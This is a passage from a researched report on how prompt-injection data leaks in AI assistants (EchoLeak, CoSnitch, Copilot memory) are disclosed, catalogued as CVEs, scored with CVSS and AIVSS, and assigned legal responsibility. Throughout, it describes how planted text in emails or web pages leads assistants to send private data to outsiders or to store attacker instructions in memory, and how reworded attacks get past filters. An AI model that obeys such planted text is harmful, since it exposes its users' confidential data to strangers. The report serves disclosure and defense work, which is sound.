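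| Public notice | An advisory, perhaps a CVE record, and the finder's own account | Perhaps a success rate in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model |
| What customers learn | Which product leaked, what type of flaw it had and whether the vendor has fixed it | How well a later model resisted a set of attacks |

Vendors describe the safety route in less detail than the security route. Anthropic gives Claude's users an email address for safety issues and jailbreaks. Google sends reports from its feedback buttons to the teams that retrain its models, and OpenAI has used newly found attacks to train its browser agent. These are sensible uses of a report, but customers can't tell from a system card's percentages whether a particular leak from last winter still works in the product they use.

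On the security route, customers also learned nothing about CoSnitch for eight months. The argument for this embargo is that an early announcement would have given attackers a working method while Copilot was still vulnerable. But it also meant that users who might have disconnected their Gmail accounts had no reason to do so. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws, but this is only weak reassurance, because Varonis doesn't run Copilot's servers and says the outgoing requests looked like Copilot's ordinary page requests.

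The repair may not have ended the problem for every user. Copilot's memory had no expiry date, and instructions planted there would survive a change of password. If an attacker had planted some before August, blocking new ones would not remove them. Neither Varonis nor TechRadar mentions a clean-up of stored memories, so TechRadar's advice that users had nothing to do may be too optimistic. Users could have checked their memory settings, but only if they knew about the flaw, so public notice can be useful even when the vendor makes the whole repair.

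The safety label can also lead finders to publish the details before there is a fix. Once a vendor has closed a report, it no longer has the good reason to ask the finder to wait that it would have while working on a repair. After Anthropic closed Rehberger's report about the code interpreter as a model safety issue, he published while the default network setting still allowed the leak.

### If the vendor declines to assign an identifier

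Under the CVE Program's rules, the CNA (numbering authority) whose scope best fits the product gets the first chance to assign an identifier. For a commercial assistant, that is usually the vendor. If the vendor declines, the next step depends on why it declined and whether the leak is already public.

- **The leak is public.** The vendor has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses, stays silent or has already announced that it won't assign identifiers to such flaws, a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs, must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If so, the Root must direct another suitable CNA or a "CNA of last resort" to assign the identifier.
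- **The leak is private, and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability.** The finder has to use the CVE Program's dispute process.
- **The leak is private, and the vendor accepts that it is a vulnerability but won't assign an identifier.** No dispute is necessary. A finder that is itself a CNA with a suitable scope can assign one directly or ask a CNA of last resort to do it.

The safety label therefore matters most while a leak is still private. A vendor that says "this is model behaviour" is in effect denying that a vulnerability exists, which leads to a dispute. The way forward is easier if the vendor says only that it doesn't number flaws on its own servers. The rules also give a frustrated researcher a reason to publish the leak, because a Root must then consider it, but publishing harms users who are still exposed.

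A researcher can sometimes get a CVE record published even if the vendor doesn't at first regard the issue as a vulnerability. The CVE Board discussed one such case at its January 2026 meeting. A second CNA took up the researcher's case and, after the organisation that oversees both CNAs had put them in contact, published the record itself. The minutes don't name the companies or say whether the product used AI.

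In the minutes, board members also warned that the 72-hour limit for assigning an identifier starts only once somebody has determined that a vulnerability exists, which could take much longer. The August 2026 rules set the deadline at 72 hours after the Root learns of the vendor's refusal, but the Root must first determine for itself that a vulnerability exists, which is likely to be the hard part for an injection leak.

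CNAs of last resort also have growing queues. Daniel Larson of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described having to make decisions from incomplete technical information at a forum on AI-assisted bug hunting, according to notes published by the CVE Program (2026). These CNAs rely on suppliers to explain their own products, and overloaded suppliers may not respond in time. A supplier that disputes the classification has less reason to help.

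A vendor can lose its right of first refusal to assign a CVE identifier. Under rule 3.2.4.2, added in August 2026, a CNA must offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that would obstruct assignment or publication. Anthropic requires researchers in its bounty programme to wait for written confirmation before disclosing anything. If a vendor made such terms a condition of every request, the finder could go to another CNA. The vendor would avoid this problem by accepting CVE requests at an ordinary email address, outside the bounty.

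### When in doubt, assign

Three other rules favour assigning identifiers to injection leaks, though they differ in strength. Rule 4.2.3 is mandatory and bars decisions based solely on the type of technology. It covers cloud services as well as AI. The CVE Program (2024) published notes from a 2024 workshop that summarise this neutrality as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" and list it among the three biggest changes to the rules.

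Rule 4.2.7 recommends assigning an identifier even without a fix, so the lack of a known way to stop prompt injection isn't a fair reason for a vendor to refuse one. Rule 4.4.3 favours assignment in unclear cases so that people can at least discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue under a common name. Both rules are recommendations, and a vendor that feels certain the leak is a safety matter may not consider the case unclear.

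Secrecy is a larger loophole than either of these. CNAs must not assign an identifier to a vulnerability that they don't intend to disclose, unless it is already public or somebody else is expected to publish it. So if a vendor quietly fixes a leak on its own servers and the finder never publishes, the leak can stay out of the catalogue without the vendor breaking this rule. The rules do recommend disclosure if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if people outside the company need to act or assess their risk. The possible leftovers in Copilot's memory are an example of that need.

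### One identifier or thousands?

If hundreds of products can leak because they all use language models that follow planted instructions, the CVE Program could count one vulnerability or hundreds. Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, and it turns on whether a secure way of using that functionality exists:

- If it does, each vulnerable product must have its own identifier, since its maker could have used the functionality securely.
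- If it doesn't, all the products must share one identifier.
- If the CNA isn't sure, it should assign separate identifiers.

Some applications can use a model without risking a leak to outsiders even if the model follows instructions in hostile text, for example because they have no way to send data out. The shared identifier applies only when there is "no option" for secure use, so the more natural reading is that each vulnerable application gets its own identifier.

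A vendor might instead describe the functionality more narrowly, as reading strangers' messages and acting on them with access to private data. No known design can guarantee that an assistant doing this will never leak data through a reply its user has approved, so under that description every such assistant might share an identifier. But a CNA that found the two descriptions equally plausible would be uncertain, and the rule recommends separate identifiers in that case too.

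Separate identifiers are also more useful. The GitLab leak, CVE-2024-3303, is a flaw in the application. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reproduces its record, which lists the affected versions and the fixed ones, such as 17.8.2. A company that runs GitLab on its own machines can check its version and update. A single record for prompt injection in general would cover nearly every assistant on the market and offer no update to install. NVIDIA objects to identifiers for models for a similar reason.

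Attributing a flaw to the model could also leave a report with no vendor willing to assign an identifier. When a CNA finds a vulnerability in a component from a supplier that is also a CNA, rule 4.2.16.6 requires it to notify the supplier and let it decide first. If Microsoft had attributed EchoLeak to OpenAI's GPT-4, OpenAI might have declined as well. OpenAI is now a CNA, but its assignment policy excludes model safety issues. The finder would then have needed a dispute or a Root's decision to get an identifier for a leak in a Microsoft product. Microsoft avoided this by assigning the identifier to Copilot.

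### The AI Working Group's playbook

The CVE Program set up its AI Working Group in August 2024 to clarify cases like these. The group surveyed its members on which cases deserved an identifier, and the CVE Board's minutes for 22 January 2025 describe the results as "surprisingly mixed". Two weeks earlier, the Board had heard that the group was drafting a document to guide CNAs once there was a consensus.

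According to Keller in *No CVE, no problem*, the group concluded early on that a prompt injection that only gets past a detector would generally not qualify for a CVE identifier, but one that exposes personal data could. The CVE rules make the same distinction between a bypass and a leak. Keller's account is second-hand, and he works for a company that sells vulnerability management software.

The group had a draft playbook by October 2025. It places most problems in applications and also covers flaws in how software loads model files. The CVE Board asked for clearer guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit, and members had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. The formal rules have changed less. The August 2026 version clarifies how to treat bypassed detectors and insecure defaults, which both matter for injection, but its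 list of changes includes nothing specific to AI.

### Which AI companies assign identifiers to hosted leaks?

OpenAI, a CNA for its own products, says in its assignment policy that it will generally assign identifiers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes but not to "server-side issues" (OpenAI, 2025). The policy also excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", a term that combines the two labels in this debate and covers jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. A leak in ChatGPT could therefore go without an identifier for either reason. The policy would generally exclude even an ordinary web flaw like the faulty preview window that let Check Point get around Lockdown Mode, because it is a server-side problem.

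Keller says a group of seven ChatGPT flaws lacks identifiers because such cases concern a system's behaviour and not a discrete defect. OpenAI's policy on servers is a simpler explanation, and it would apply however clear the defect was.

It is doubtful whether that policy fits the CVE rules. Rule 4.2.3 forbids a CNA from refusing solely because a product is a cloud service. OpenAI could reply that it refuses because users have nothing to install, not because of the technology, and the word "generally" allows exceptions. But the rules recommend an identifier for any vulnerability that is public, including one that needs no action from users. Because OpenAI has announced its position in advance, a finder who publishes a ChatGPT leak can ask a Root to take up the case.

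Microsoft takes the opposite approach. Besides EchoLeak and CoSnitch, it has assigned an identifier to a Microsoft 365 Copilot leak, which GCVE (2026) lists as CVE-2026-24299 with the tag "Exclusively Hosted Service". CNAs must use this tag when a product exists only on the supplier's servers. The record names the product and classifies the flaw as command injection, but has a dash where a record for installed software would give version numbers. Amazon also assigned an identifier to the flaw in Kiro Web, which it hosts.

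*Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July 2026. Flaws in Claude Code, which runs on the user's own machine, already had CVE identifiers. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* lists CVE-2026-21852, a data exfiltration flaw, and tells users to update to version 2.0.65. Becoming a CNA doesn't commit Anthropic to assigning identifiers to leaks in its hosted chat product, as OpenAI's policy illustrates.

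CISA, which funds the CVE Program, wants more AI companies to take part in it. CISA official Lindsey Cerkovnik said in April that they "should be better represented", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). A vendor that joins can assign identifiers faster, but it also gains first refusal over reports about its own products, which is a drawback for researchers.

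Some of this interest is in a different job, numbering the many flaws that AI models now find in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions for AI companies that want to do this. They may not assign an identifier if the product's supplier is itself a CNA, so another AI company couldn't use the pilot to number a leak that OpenAI had declined to number.

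These differences limit what anyone can learn by counting records. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, presented at the AISec workshop, Maugeri (2025) examined about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025, using AI agents that proposed and criticised classifications. The agents marked about 1.57% of the records as relevant to AI. Traditional flaws in the software that AI systems depend on made up 1.05% of all records (roughly 1,340), and adversarial attacks on AI made up 0.52% (roughly 670).

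The two-to-one ratio fits the working group's view that most problems are in the surrounding software. But the catalogue contains only what CNAs chose to number, and leaks in hosted assistants may be missing because of policies like OpenAI's. Maugeri found more records with adversarial implications from 2024 onwards, which could mean more attacks, more willingness to disclose them, or both. The study recommends reading full advisories in future, since the records often lack detail.

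### What "patched" can mean

Microsoft "patched" CoSnitch, but customers can't tell from that word whether the company closed a channel, updated a filter or retrained a model. Any of these can stop the original attack, but each has to be tested differently and can fail later in different ways.

**A closed channel** is the easiest fix to verify. Anthropic's proxy for Claude Cowork rejects uploads that carry somebody else's key, so a tester can send such an upload directly, without persuading the model to do anything, and should see it rejected every time. The fix can still fail if a later feature opens another route or if the rule is too narrow. Salesforce's link filter, for example, did not stop DNS lookups.

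Testers should try reworded attacks on an updated filter as well as the original, because the update may block only that one message. They should also try legitimate messages that resemble the attacks, because the vendor will probably loosen a filter that blocks too much useful text. Attackers can still find new wording that gets past the filter later, even if the product hasn't changed.

**A retrained model** may obey the planted text less often but still not be certain to ignore it. A tester therefore has to repeat the attack, and needs more attempts if it rarely worked before. Assuming independent attempts, an attack that succeeded half the time would fail five times in a row by chance only about 3% of the time. One that succeeded 2% of the time would have to fail 149 times in a row before the probability of such a run by chance fell below 5% (0.98<sup>149</sup> is about 0.049). Further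 training can also undo the improvement, as Google's bounty staff have seen, and a vendor may switch the product to a different model.

For CoSnitch, a tester could quickly check whether a link still runs a prompt automatically, because ordinary web code controls that. Testing the memory flaw would take longer if Microsoft had only trained Copilot to ignore hidden text in web pages. If the software now asked users to approve every new memory from a web page, the test would again be simple.

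The type of repair also affects how the CVE Program treats a later failure. Under rule 4.2.8, a CNA may treat the insecurity left by an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability or keep it under the existing identifier. If a vendor's only repair was a better filter and somebody gets past it, the vendor might cite the rule on imperfect detectors to avoid a second record. But that rule doesn't excuse a leak that still occurs.

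Customers of hosted products can rarely check any of this. A Claude Code user can compare version numbers, but somebody who opens Copilot in a browser can't tell which version of the model, filter or web code produced an answer. Vendors could help a good deal by stating in each advisory which type of change they made, and they could do this without publishing the attack.

### Reporting flaws that aren't vulnerabilities

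Some AI flaws deserve a public record even though they don't meet the CVE definition, such as an assistant attaching a confidential salary file to a client's email with no attacker involved. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a reporting system for such cases in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They recommend standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and protect researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone affected.

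Shared reporting infrastructure would make it easier to disclose flaws that affect several AI services. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers who find such a flaw to report it separately to each company. A researcher whose planted text works on five assistants may face five forms and five definitions of a vulnerability, and one company may publish while another is still working on a repair. Standard reports that include the model version, the settings and the number of attempts would also help staff reproduce attacks that work only some of the time.

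One objection is that accepting every kind of AI flaw would bring in more reports, including jailbreaks that differ only in their wording. Participants in the CVE Program's July 2026 forum already complained of duplicates, false positives and reports with invented details, and many found the demands on them hard to sustain. But speakers there also asked for short reports with evidence that maintainers could use to reproduce the problem, which a well-designed standard form could require. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued at the forum that a growing catalogue is no catastrophe, because CVE exists to name flaws and only a small share of them need urgent action.

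NVIDIA's complaint about identifiers that lead to no repair also applies to flaw reports, but less strongly, because a flaw report doesn't have to be a CVE record and can help a company decide whether to connect an assistant to its mail even if no patch exists. The risk of sharing is a stronger objection. A jailbreak or injection that works on many companies' models may have no quick fix at any of them, so each additional recipient makes a leak of the method more likely without bringing a repair much closer. A coordinator could limit this risk by sharing the mechanism widely and the working attack text only with those who need it for testing.

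A wider system could also make the classification problem worse. If vendors had an accepted channel for "AI flaws", they might send injection leaks there too and come to see not publishing an advisory as normal. OpenAI's safety bounty already accepts such leaks alongside issues that need not be vulnerabilities. Vendors could guard against this by sending any report that demonstrates data theft to the security team first, with a copy to the people who train the model.

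## How should the severity of an injection leak be scored?

An injection leak needs two scores, one for how much harm a successful attack would do and one for how often the attack succeeds. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the security industry's usual scale, measures the harm but has almost no way to express a success rate. Assessors can also disagree about the harm. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5, because they differed on whether the attack had crossed a security boundary and whether it had altered anything.

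### How CVSS 3.1 works

CVSS turns a set of multiple-choice ratings into a number. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or more are Critical. Version 4.0 is the newest, but version 3 was still the most widely used when Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues compared four scoring systems in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025).

In version 3.1, an assessor rates a flaw on eight base metrics. Four of them describe how easy it is to exploit:

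- Attack vector is how close the attacker has to be. A planted email can come from anywhere on the internet, so it gets the most serious rating, "network".
- Attack complexity is low if the attacker can expect repeated success, and high if success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control.
- Privileges required is whether the attacker first needs an account on the system.
- User interaction is whether somebody other than the attacker has to do something before the attack can work.

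Three more metrics rate the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. The last metric, scope, is "changed" if a flaw in one component harms something under a different security authority, such as a system with its own access rules.

### EchoLeak's two scores

The EchoLeak record at GCVE contains ratings from both Microsoft and the NVD. Both agreed that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network, with low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction. Both also rated the harm to confidentiality as high and the harm to availability as none. They disagreed on scope, which Microsoft rated as changed and the NVD as unchanged, and on harm to integrity, which Microsoft rated as low and the NVD as none.

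CVSS gives each rating a fixed weight. The four exploitability weights multiply to the same figure for both assessors:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

CVSS gives high harm to confidentiality a weight of 0.56. If the scope is unchanged, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60, and the total is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. If the scope has changed, a different formula puts the impact at 3.99 and multiplies the total by 1.08, which gives 8.51 and rounds up to 8.6. Adding low harm to integrity raises the impact to 4.72 and the final score to 9.3.

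| Scope | Harm to integrity | Score | Band | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 7.5 | High | NVD |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 | High | Nobody |
| Changed | None | 8.6 | High | Nobody |
| Changed | Low | 9.3 | Critical | Microsoft |

EchoLeak is Critical only if the assessor accepts both of Microsoft's judgements, that the scope changed and that the impact on integrity was low. The record doesn't explain either assessor's choices, but there is a reasonable case for each. Copilot's model followed the attacker's instructions, while the stolen data belonged to mail and file systems with their own access rules. An assessor could treat the model and those systems as separate domains, which would mean the scope changed. But Copilot read the data with the employee's own permissions as part of a single product, which suggests that the scope did not change. Microsoft may have rated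 integrity as low because the attacker controlled part of Copilot's answer and kept the email out of its citations.

Both assessors rated EchoLeak as requiring no user interaction, which is also open to question. The attack did nothing until the employee asked Copilot something, and on a strict reading of CVSS 3.1 that counts as user interaction, even if the attack is described as "zero-click". If both had rated interaction as required, Microsoft's score would have been 8.2 and the NVD's 6.5, each one severity band lower.

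Readers may see only one of the two scores. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists EchoLeak as 9.3 (Critical), while Aqua Security's vulnerability database lists it as 7.5 (High). A company that fixes Critical flaws first could treat EchoLeak differently depending on which page its staff read.

### Fewer second opinions from the NVD

A leak like EchoLeak would now probably get only the vendor's score. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the NVD, used to score every CVE record itself. On 15 April 2026, it stopped routinely scoring records that already have a score from the organisation that assigned the identifier (NIST, 2026). Anyone can still request a separate score by email.

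NIST made the change because it could not keep up with submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST added details to almost 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any previous year, but the backlog kept growing. NIST's Harold Booth told a conference, "Our ability to keep up is just not there," as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

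The change isn't specific to AI, but AI vendors often assign identifiers for their own products, so the only published score will often be the vendor's. Vendors don't always give the lower score. In the EchoLeak case, Microsoft's was the higher of the two, and Microsoft knew more about the flaw. The public description was one sentence about a command injection that discloses information, so an outside analyst had no reason to think that anything had been altered. Losing the second score may therefore reduce accuracy only a little, but it removes an independent check.

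Leaks in less prominent AI products may get no score. NIST now adds details promptly only to records that meet its priority criteria, which favour flaws with the greatest potential for widespread harm. If a small vendor publishes a record that has no score and doesn't meet those criteria, customers will have to request a score or work one out themselves. Leaks without a CVE identifier, including most of those on OpenAI's servers, were never in the NVD.

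### Two sets of ratings in CVSS 4.0

CVSS 4.0 replaces scope with a second set of harm ratings. The assessor rates confidentiality, integrity and availability once for the vulnerable system and again for any "subsequent" systems that the attack reaches through it. OWASP considers the second set especially important for AI agents and advises assessors to count every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools or other agents.

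Under CVSS 4.0, an assessor would still have to decide whether an employee's mailbox is part of Copilot or a subsequent system. But readers could see which system was harmed, whereas version 3.1 only marks the scope as "changed" and raises the whole score. Version 4.0 also separates active from passive user interaction, and the passive category would fit an employee who asks Copilot an ordinary question. INCIBE lists EchoLeak's version 4.0 score as pending.

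### Microsoft's own tiers

Microsoft also rates severity in words, not numbers. In its classification for AI systems, an injection that lets an attacker steal another user's data is Critical if it needs no user interaction, and Important if it needs some, such as one or more clicks. The same ratings apply if the attacker can perform privileged actions on the user's behalf. Microsoft lists no severity for an injection that only influences what the model writes.

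These tiers don't always match the CVSS bands. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) lists a data leak in Copilot's Business Chat that Microsoft called Critical, though its CVSS score was in the High band, with scope unchanged. The cause of that leak isn't public. Microsoft gave a later Copilot leak, caused by command injection, the same base ratings as EchoLeak, including changed scope, and the same score of 9.3, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025).

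Neither tier includes a success rate, and the number of attempts an attack takes doesn't change how private the stolen mail is. When Microsoft introduced the scale in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, it explained that the severity of this kind of flaw depends on how the product uses the manipulated response, and is higher if the response affects other users.

A better reason to leave out the rate is that it describes one version of the attacker's text, which the attacker can rewrite. In Anthropic's coding tests, a better-trained attacker was so much more successful than the first that a vendor who had lowered a leak's severity because of the first attacker's results would have badly underrated it.

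Microsoft's staff may consider "ease of exploitation", which could include how reliably an attack works. But the classification doesn't define the term, so a researcher can't predict whether an attack that works once in 200 attempts would still be rated Critical.

Microsoft's stated tier for prompt injection also doesn't depend on how sensitive the stolen data is. By contrast, when an attacker extracts another user's prompt by querying the model, Microsoft rates the flaw Important if the prompt is confidential and Low if it is public. Ignoring sensitivity is reasonable for an assistant with access to a whole mailbox, where the attacker can usually choose what to look for, but less so for an assistant that can read only a public help site.

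### What a fixed score leaves out

Attack complexity is the CVSS metric closest to a success rate, but it has only two values, low and high. Changing it from low to high would reduce Microsoft's score for EchoLeak from 9.3 to 7.5. CVSS doesn't specify a success rate that separates the two values, so assessors could disagree about an attack that works 10% of the time. One could choose "high" because the attacker can't count on any particular attempt, while another could choose "low" because sending ten more emails takes almost no effort.

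In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested whether CVSS and three other scales could distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. Three language models rated each attack, and the researchers combined the ratings and checked the models' reasoning. The scores varied little between attacks, which suggests that many of the metrics don't capture what makes one attack worse than another.

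Their method may have contributed to that result, since averaging three models' ratings tends to smooth out differences. The researchers had validated the method on a few older CVEs, where the models' ratings were close to the official ones. But the official ratings were already public, so the models might have seen them in training.

A score can also become outdated when a vendor updates its model, because the score in a CVE record stays the same until somebody changes it. CVSS has optional ratings for whether a fix and working attack code exist, and Microsoft's ratings for these lower the later Copilot flaw's score from 9.3 to 8.1. But CVSS has no rating for whether the vendor has switched to a model that follows planted text more or less often.

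Exploitation forecasts also suit hosted products poorly. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. GCVE's record listed EchoLeak's chance as 7.2% on 16 November 2026, about a year and a half after Microsoft repaired its servers. Such a forecast is useful for software that some customers haven't updated, but Copilot's customers have no outdated copy that someone could attack.

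The damage from a leak also depends on what each customer has connected to the assistant. CVSS lets an organisation replace the base ratings with its own "environmental" ones. For example, a company whose Copilot could read only material that wasn't very sensitive might lower the confidentiality rating for EchoLeak from high to low, reducing Microsoft's score of 9.3 to 7.2. A law firm could instead mark confidentiality as especially important, raising the score to 10. These adjustments work only if the organisation knows what its employees have connected.

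### Testing OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI's safety bounty accepts a third-party injection only if it works at least 50% of the time. If an attacker emails an injection to 1,000 people whose assistants read it, and it works on 10% of them, the attack would be expected to cause about 100 leaks but would fall far below the threshold. An attack that works 60% of the time but can reach only ten people would meet the threshold, although it would cause only about six leaks.

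The rule therefore doesn't work as a measure of severity. Its result also depends on what counts as an attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent seven emails, each with a 10% chance of success, would succeed at least once against 52% of victims. The seven emails might therefore meet the rule if counted as one attempt, even though none would meet it alone.

OpenAI gives no reason for the threshold in its announcement, but it makes sense as a way to limit the work of checking reports. An attack that works half the time will usually succeed within a few attempts. For a 95% chance of at least one success, staff would need 29 attempts if the attack worked 10% of the time and 299 if it worked 1% of the time. Without a minimum, researchers could also submit a recording of one lucky success, which staff would have no practical way to tell from a mistake.

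Even so, a result near 50% is hard to confirm. An attack with a true success rate of 50% will succeed in four or fewer of ten attempts about 38% of the time, so staff who try it ten times could easily reject a report that meets the rule. The success rate can also depend on the user's request. OpenAI's own example of an email attack on ChatGPT worked 50% of the time with one particular request, and it might have missed the threshold with another.

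A fairer rule would require evidence that takes little time to check. OpenAI could accept a less reliable attack if the researcher provided records of every attempt, including the failures, and showed that private data had reached an outside server more than once. OpenAI already considers some flaws outside its listed categories case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. Applying the same approach to unreliable leaks would let OpenAI accept an attack that works 10% of the time without accepting every report of an odd response.

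### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP is developing a scale specifically for AI agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version on 19 March. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds to it according to what the agent can do:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, including the agent's autonomy, tools, memory and unpredictability. The assessor scores each factor 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if criminals are using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has published a working demonstration, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. M is 1 if the product's protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

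In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually change the goal of a long-running assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack takes skill and does little direct harm. The ten factors add up to 6.5, a demonstration exists and the protections are weak:

(2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97) × 1 ≈ 7.1

The agent's abilities raise the flaw's severity from Low to High. OWASP concludes that in such a case, restricting the agent would help more than patching the flaw.

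AIVSS handles connected tools better than a CVSS base score does. It scores tool access as 0 for an agent with read-only tools and 1 for an agent with broad access to important systems. OWASP also tells organisations to reassess an agent after adding tools or changing models, which partly addresses the problem of updates.

It deals less well with success rates, because it treats unpredictability only as an extra danger. In the example, an agent whose behaviour varied between attempts would score about 0.8 points higher than one that behaved the same way every time, even if the predictable agent always obeyed the attacker. Scores also cluster near the top of the scale. Seven of OWASP's ten examples are rated Critical and the other three High, although their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4. All ten assume weak protections, but strong ones can lower a score by only a third. A leak that starts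 at 9.3 would still score at least 6.2 after a vendor had reliably closed every route by which data could leave. OWASP calls this limit provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their results.

### Do assessors agree?

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used AIVSS in *Beyond the Mandate* to score 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight raters also tested whether independent experts would arrive at the same severity bands. This is a fairly lenient test of consistency, because a band is much easier to match than an exact score. Only eight of the 48 threats reached High in any set-up, so an expert who never chose High could still match the researchers on most threats.

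Assessors can also disagree about how well a product is protected. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% of 30 ratings and were within one level on 96.7%. They mostly disagreed when documents described a control but nothing proved that the software enforced it. Setting M in AIVSS requires a similar judgement, and rating the protections as partial instead of weak would reduce a score of 9.0 to 7.5.

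Neither study had several people score the same real injection leak with CVSS, so EchoLeak's two scores are still the most direct evidence of disagreement over such a leak. Using more scales wouldn't necessarily help. Koscinski and colleagues applied four scoring systems, including CVSS and EPSS, to 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities and found very little agreement about which were most urgent. Flaws that attackers later exploited tended to have higher CVSS scores. But EPSS had put the chance of exploitation above 50% for fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws before the US government added them to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

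### Reporting the rate alongside the score

Safety evaluations report how often attacks succeed but not how severe the results are, which is the opposite limitation to CVSS. The rate is also an average over many attacks on a model, while a CVSS score describes one flaw in one product. Nobody can tell from OpenAI's 0.21% rate for GPT-6 Astra how often a particular email would succeed against a particular assistant.

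Multiplying the severity score by the attack's success rate can make a widespread leak look trivial. A score of 9.3 and a success rate of 10% give 0.93, even if the leak affects 100 people in every 1,000. OWASP warns that AIVSS scores only rank severity, so the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. The same is true of CVSS scores.

Vendors could instead publish the success rate next to the score, along with the number of attempts, the model version and the test account's access. A customer could then estimate the number of leaks from the success rate and the number of employees who use the assistant. They could judge the harm of each leak from what those employees have connected to it. For a hosted product, the vendor would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

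## Who is responsible under law, standards and product terms?

EU law places most of the duties for a prompt injection leak on the company that sells the product under its own name, even if another firm supplies the model. Calling the leak a model safety failure doesn't remove those duties. But the EU's main product cybersecurity law generally doesn't cover an assistant that people use only in a web browser, and the EU's new liability rules don't entitle people to compensation merely because a stranger copied their email.

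### Four parties to one leak

Suppose a software company builds an email assistant that uses another firm's model over the internet. An accounting firm buys the assistant and connects its mailboxes. A stranger emails one of the firm's employees. When the employee later asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail, it sends a client's tax records to the stranger.

| Party | What it could have done | What it couldn't do |
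|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to resist planted text; tell the software company how often attacks succeed and when the model changes | Choose which mailboxes and tools the model can reach |
| Application builder (the software company) | Restrict tools and destinations; set safe defaults; log what the assistant does | Guarantee that a rented model ignores planted text |
| Deploying organisation (the accounting firm) | Keep tax records out of reach; turn off features it doesn't need | Change the model or the software's network rules |
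| User (the employee) | Refuse a suspicious request for approval, if the assistant asks | See hidden text, or stop a transfer that needs no approval |

The software company could have prevented this leak most reliably, because it decided what the assistant could read and where it could send data. The accounting firm deserves more blame if it switched off a protection or connected records the assistant didn't need. The model developer deserves more if it overstated the model's resistance to prompt injection or replaced the model without notice. The employee used the product for its ordinary purpose.

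David C also says that security teams and risk owners, such as those at the accounting firm, need to know that injection is a residual risk that no add-on product can remove. He recommends logging tool calls, and potentially everything the model reads and writes. An attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls could reveal it early. With a hosted assistant, the accounting firm can check for these only if the software company gives it the logs, which is a good reason to put them in the contract.

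### Can a warning make the user responsible?

Vendors often respond to the remaining risk by asking users to monitor the assistant or keep sensitive files away from it, as Anthropic did before it closed the upload route in Claude Cowork. They argue that they disclosed the risk and the user chose to turn the feature on. This argument has some merit, because the vendor can't know which of a customer's files are sensitive, and some customers will reasonably accept a small risk for a useful tool.

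Users can't watch for invisible text, and the data may leave before the assistant shows anything unusual. Advice to withhold sensitive files is easier to follow, but an email assistant that can't read confidential mail is of little use to an accounting firm. The argument that users chose the risky setting is also weak if it was on by default or their employer turned it on.

A warning is fairer when the person who receives it can do something about the risk. An administrator who reads "This setting lets the assistant contact outside websites, and you can turn it off here" can decide whether to leave the setting on. But an employee who is told to "stop the assistant if it behaves unexpectedly" has to detect an attack that the vendor's own classifier missed.

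EU law requires some warnings but doesn't treat them as a general substitute for a safer product. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, will require manufacturers to describe foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. If one of the Act's security requirements doesn't apply to a product but a related risk remains, the manufacturer may address it by informing users or by limiting the product to trusted environments, though that limit would be hard to apply to an assistant that reads mail from strangers.

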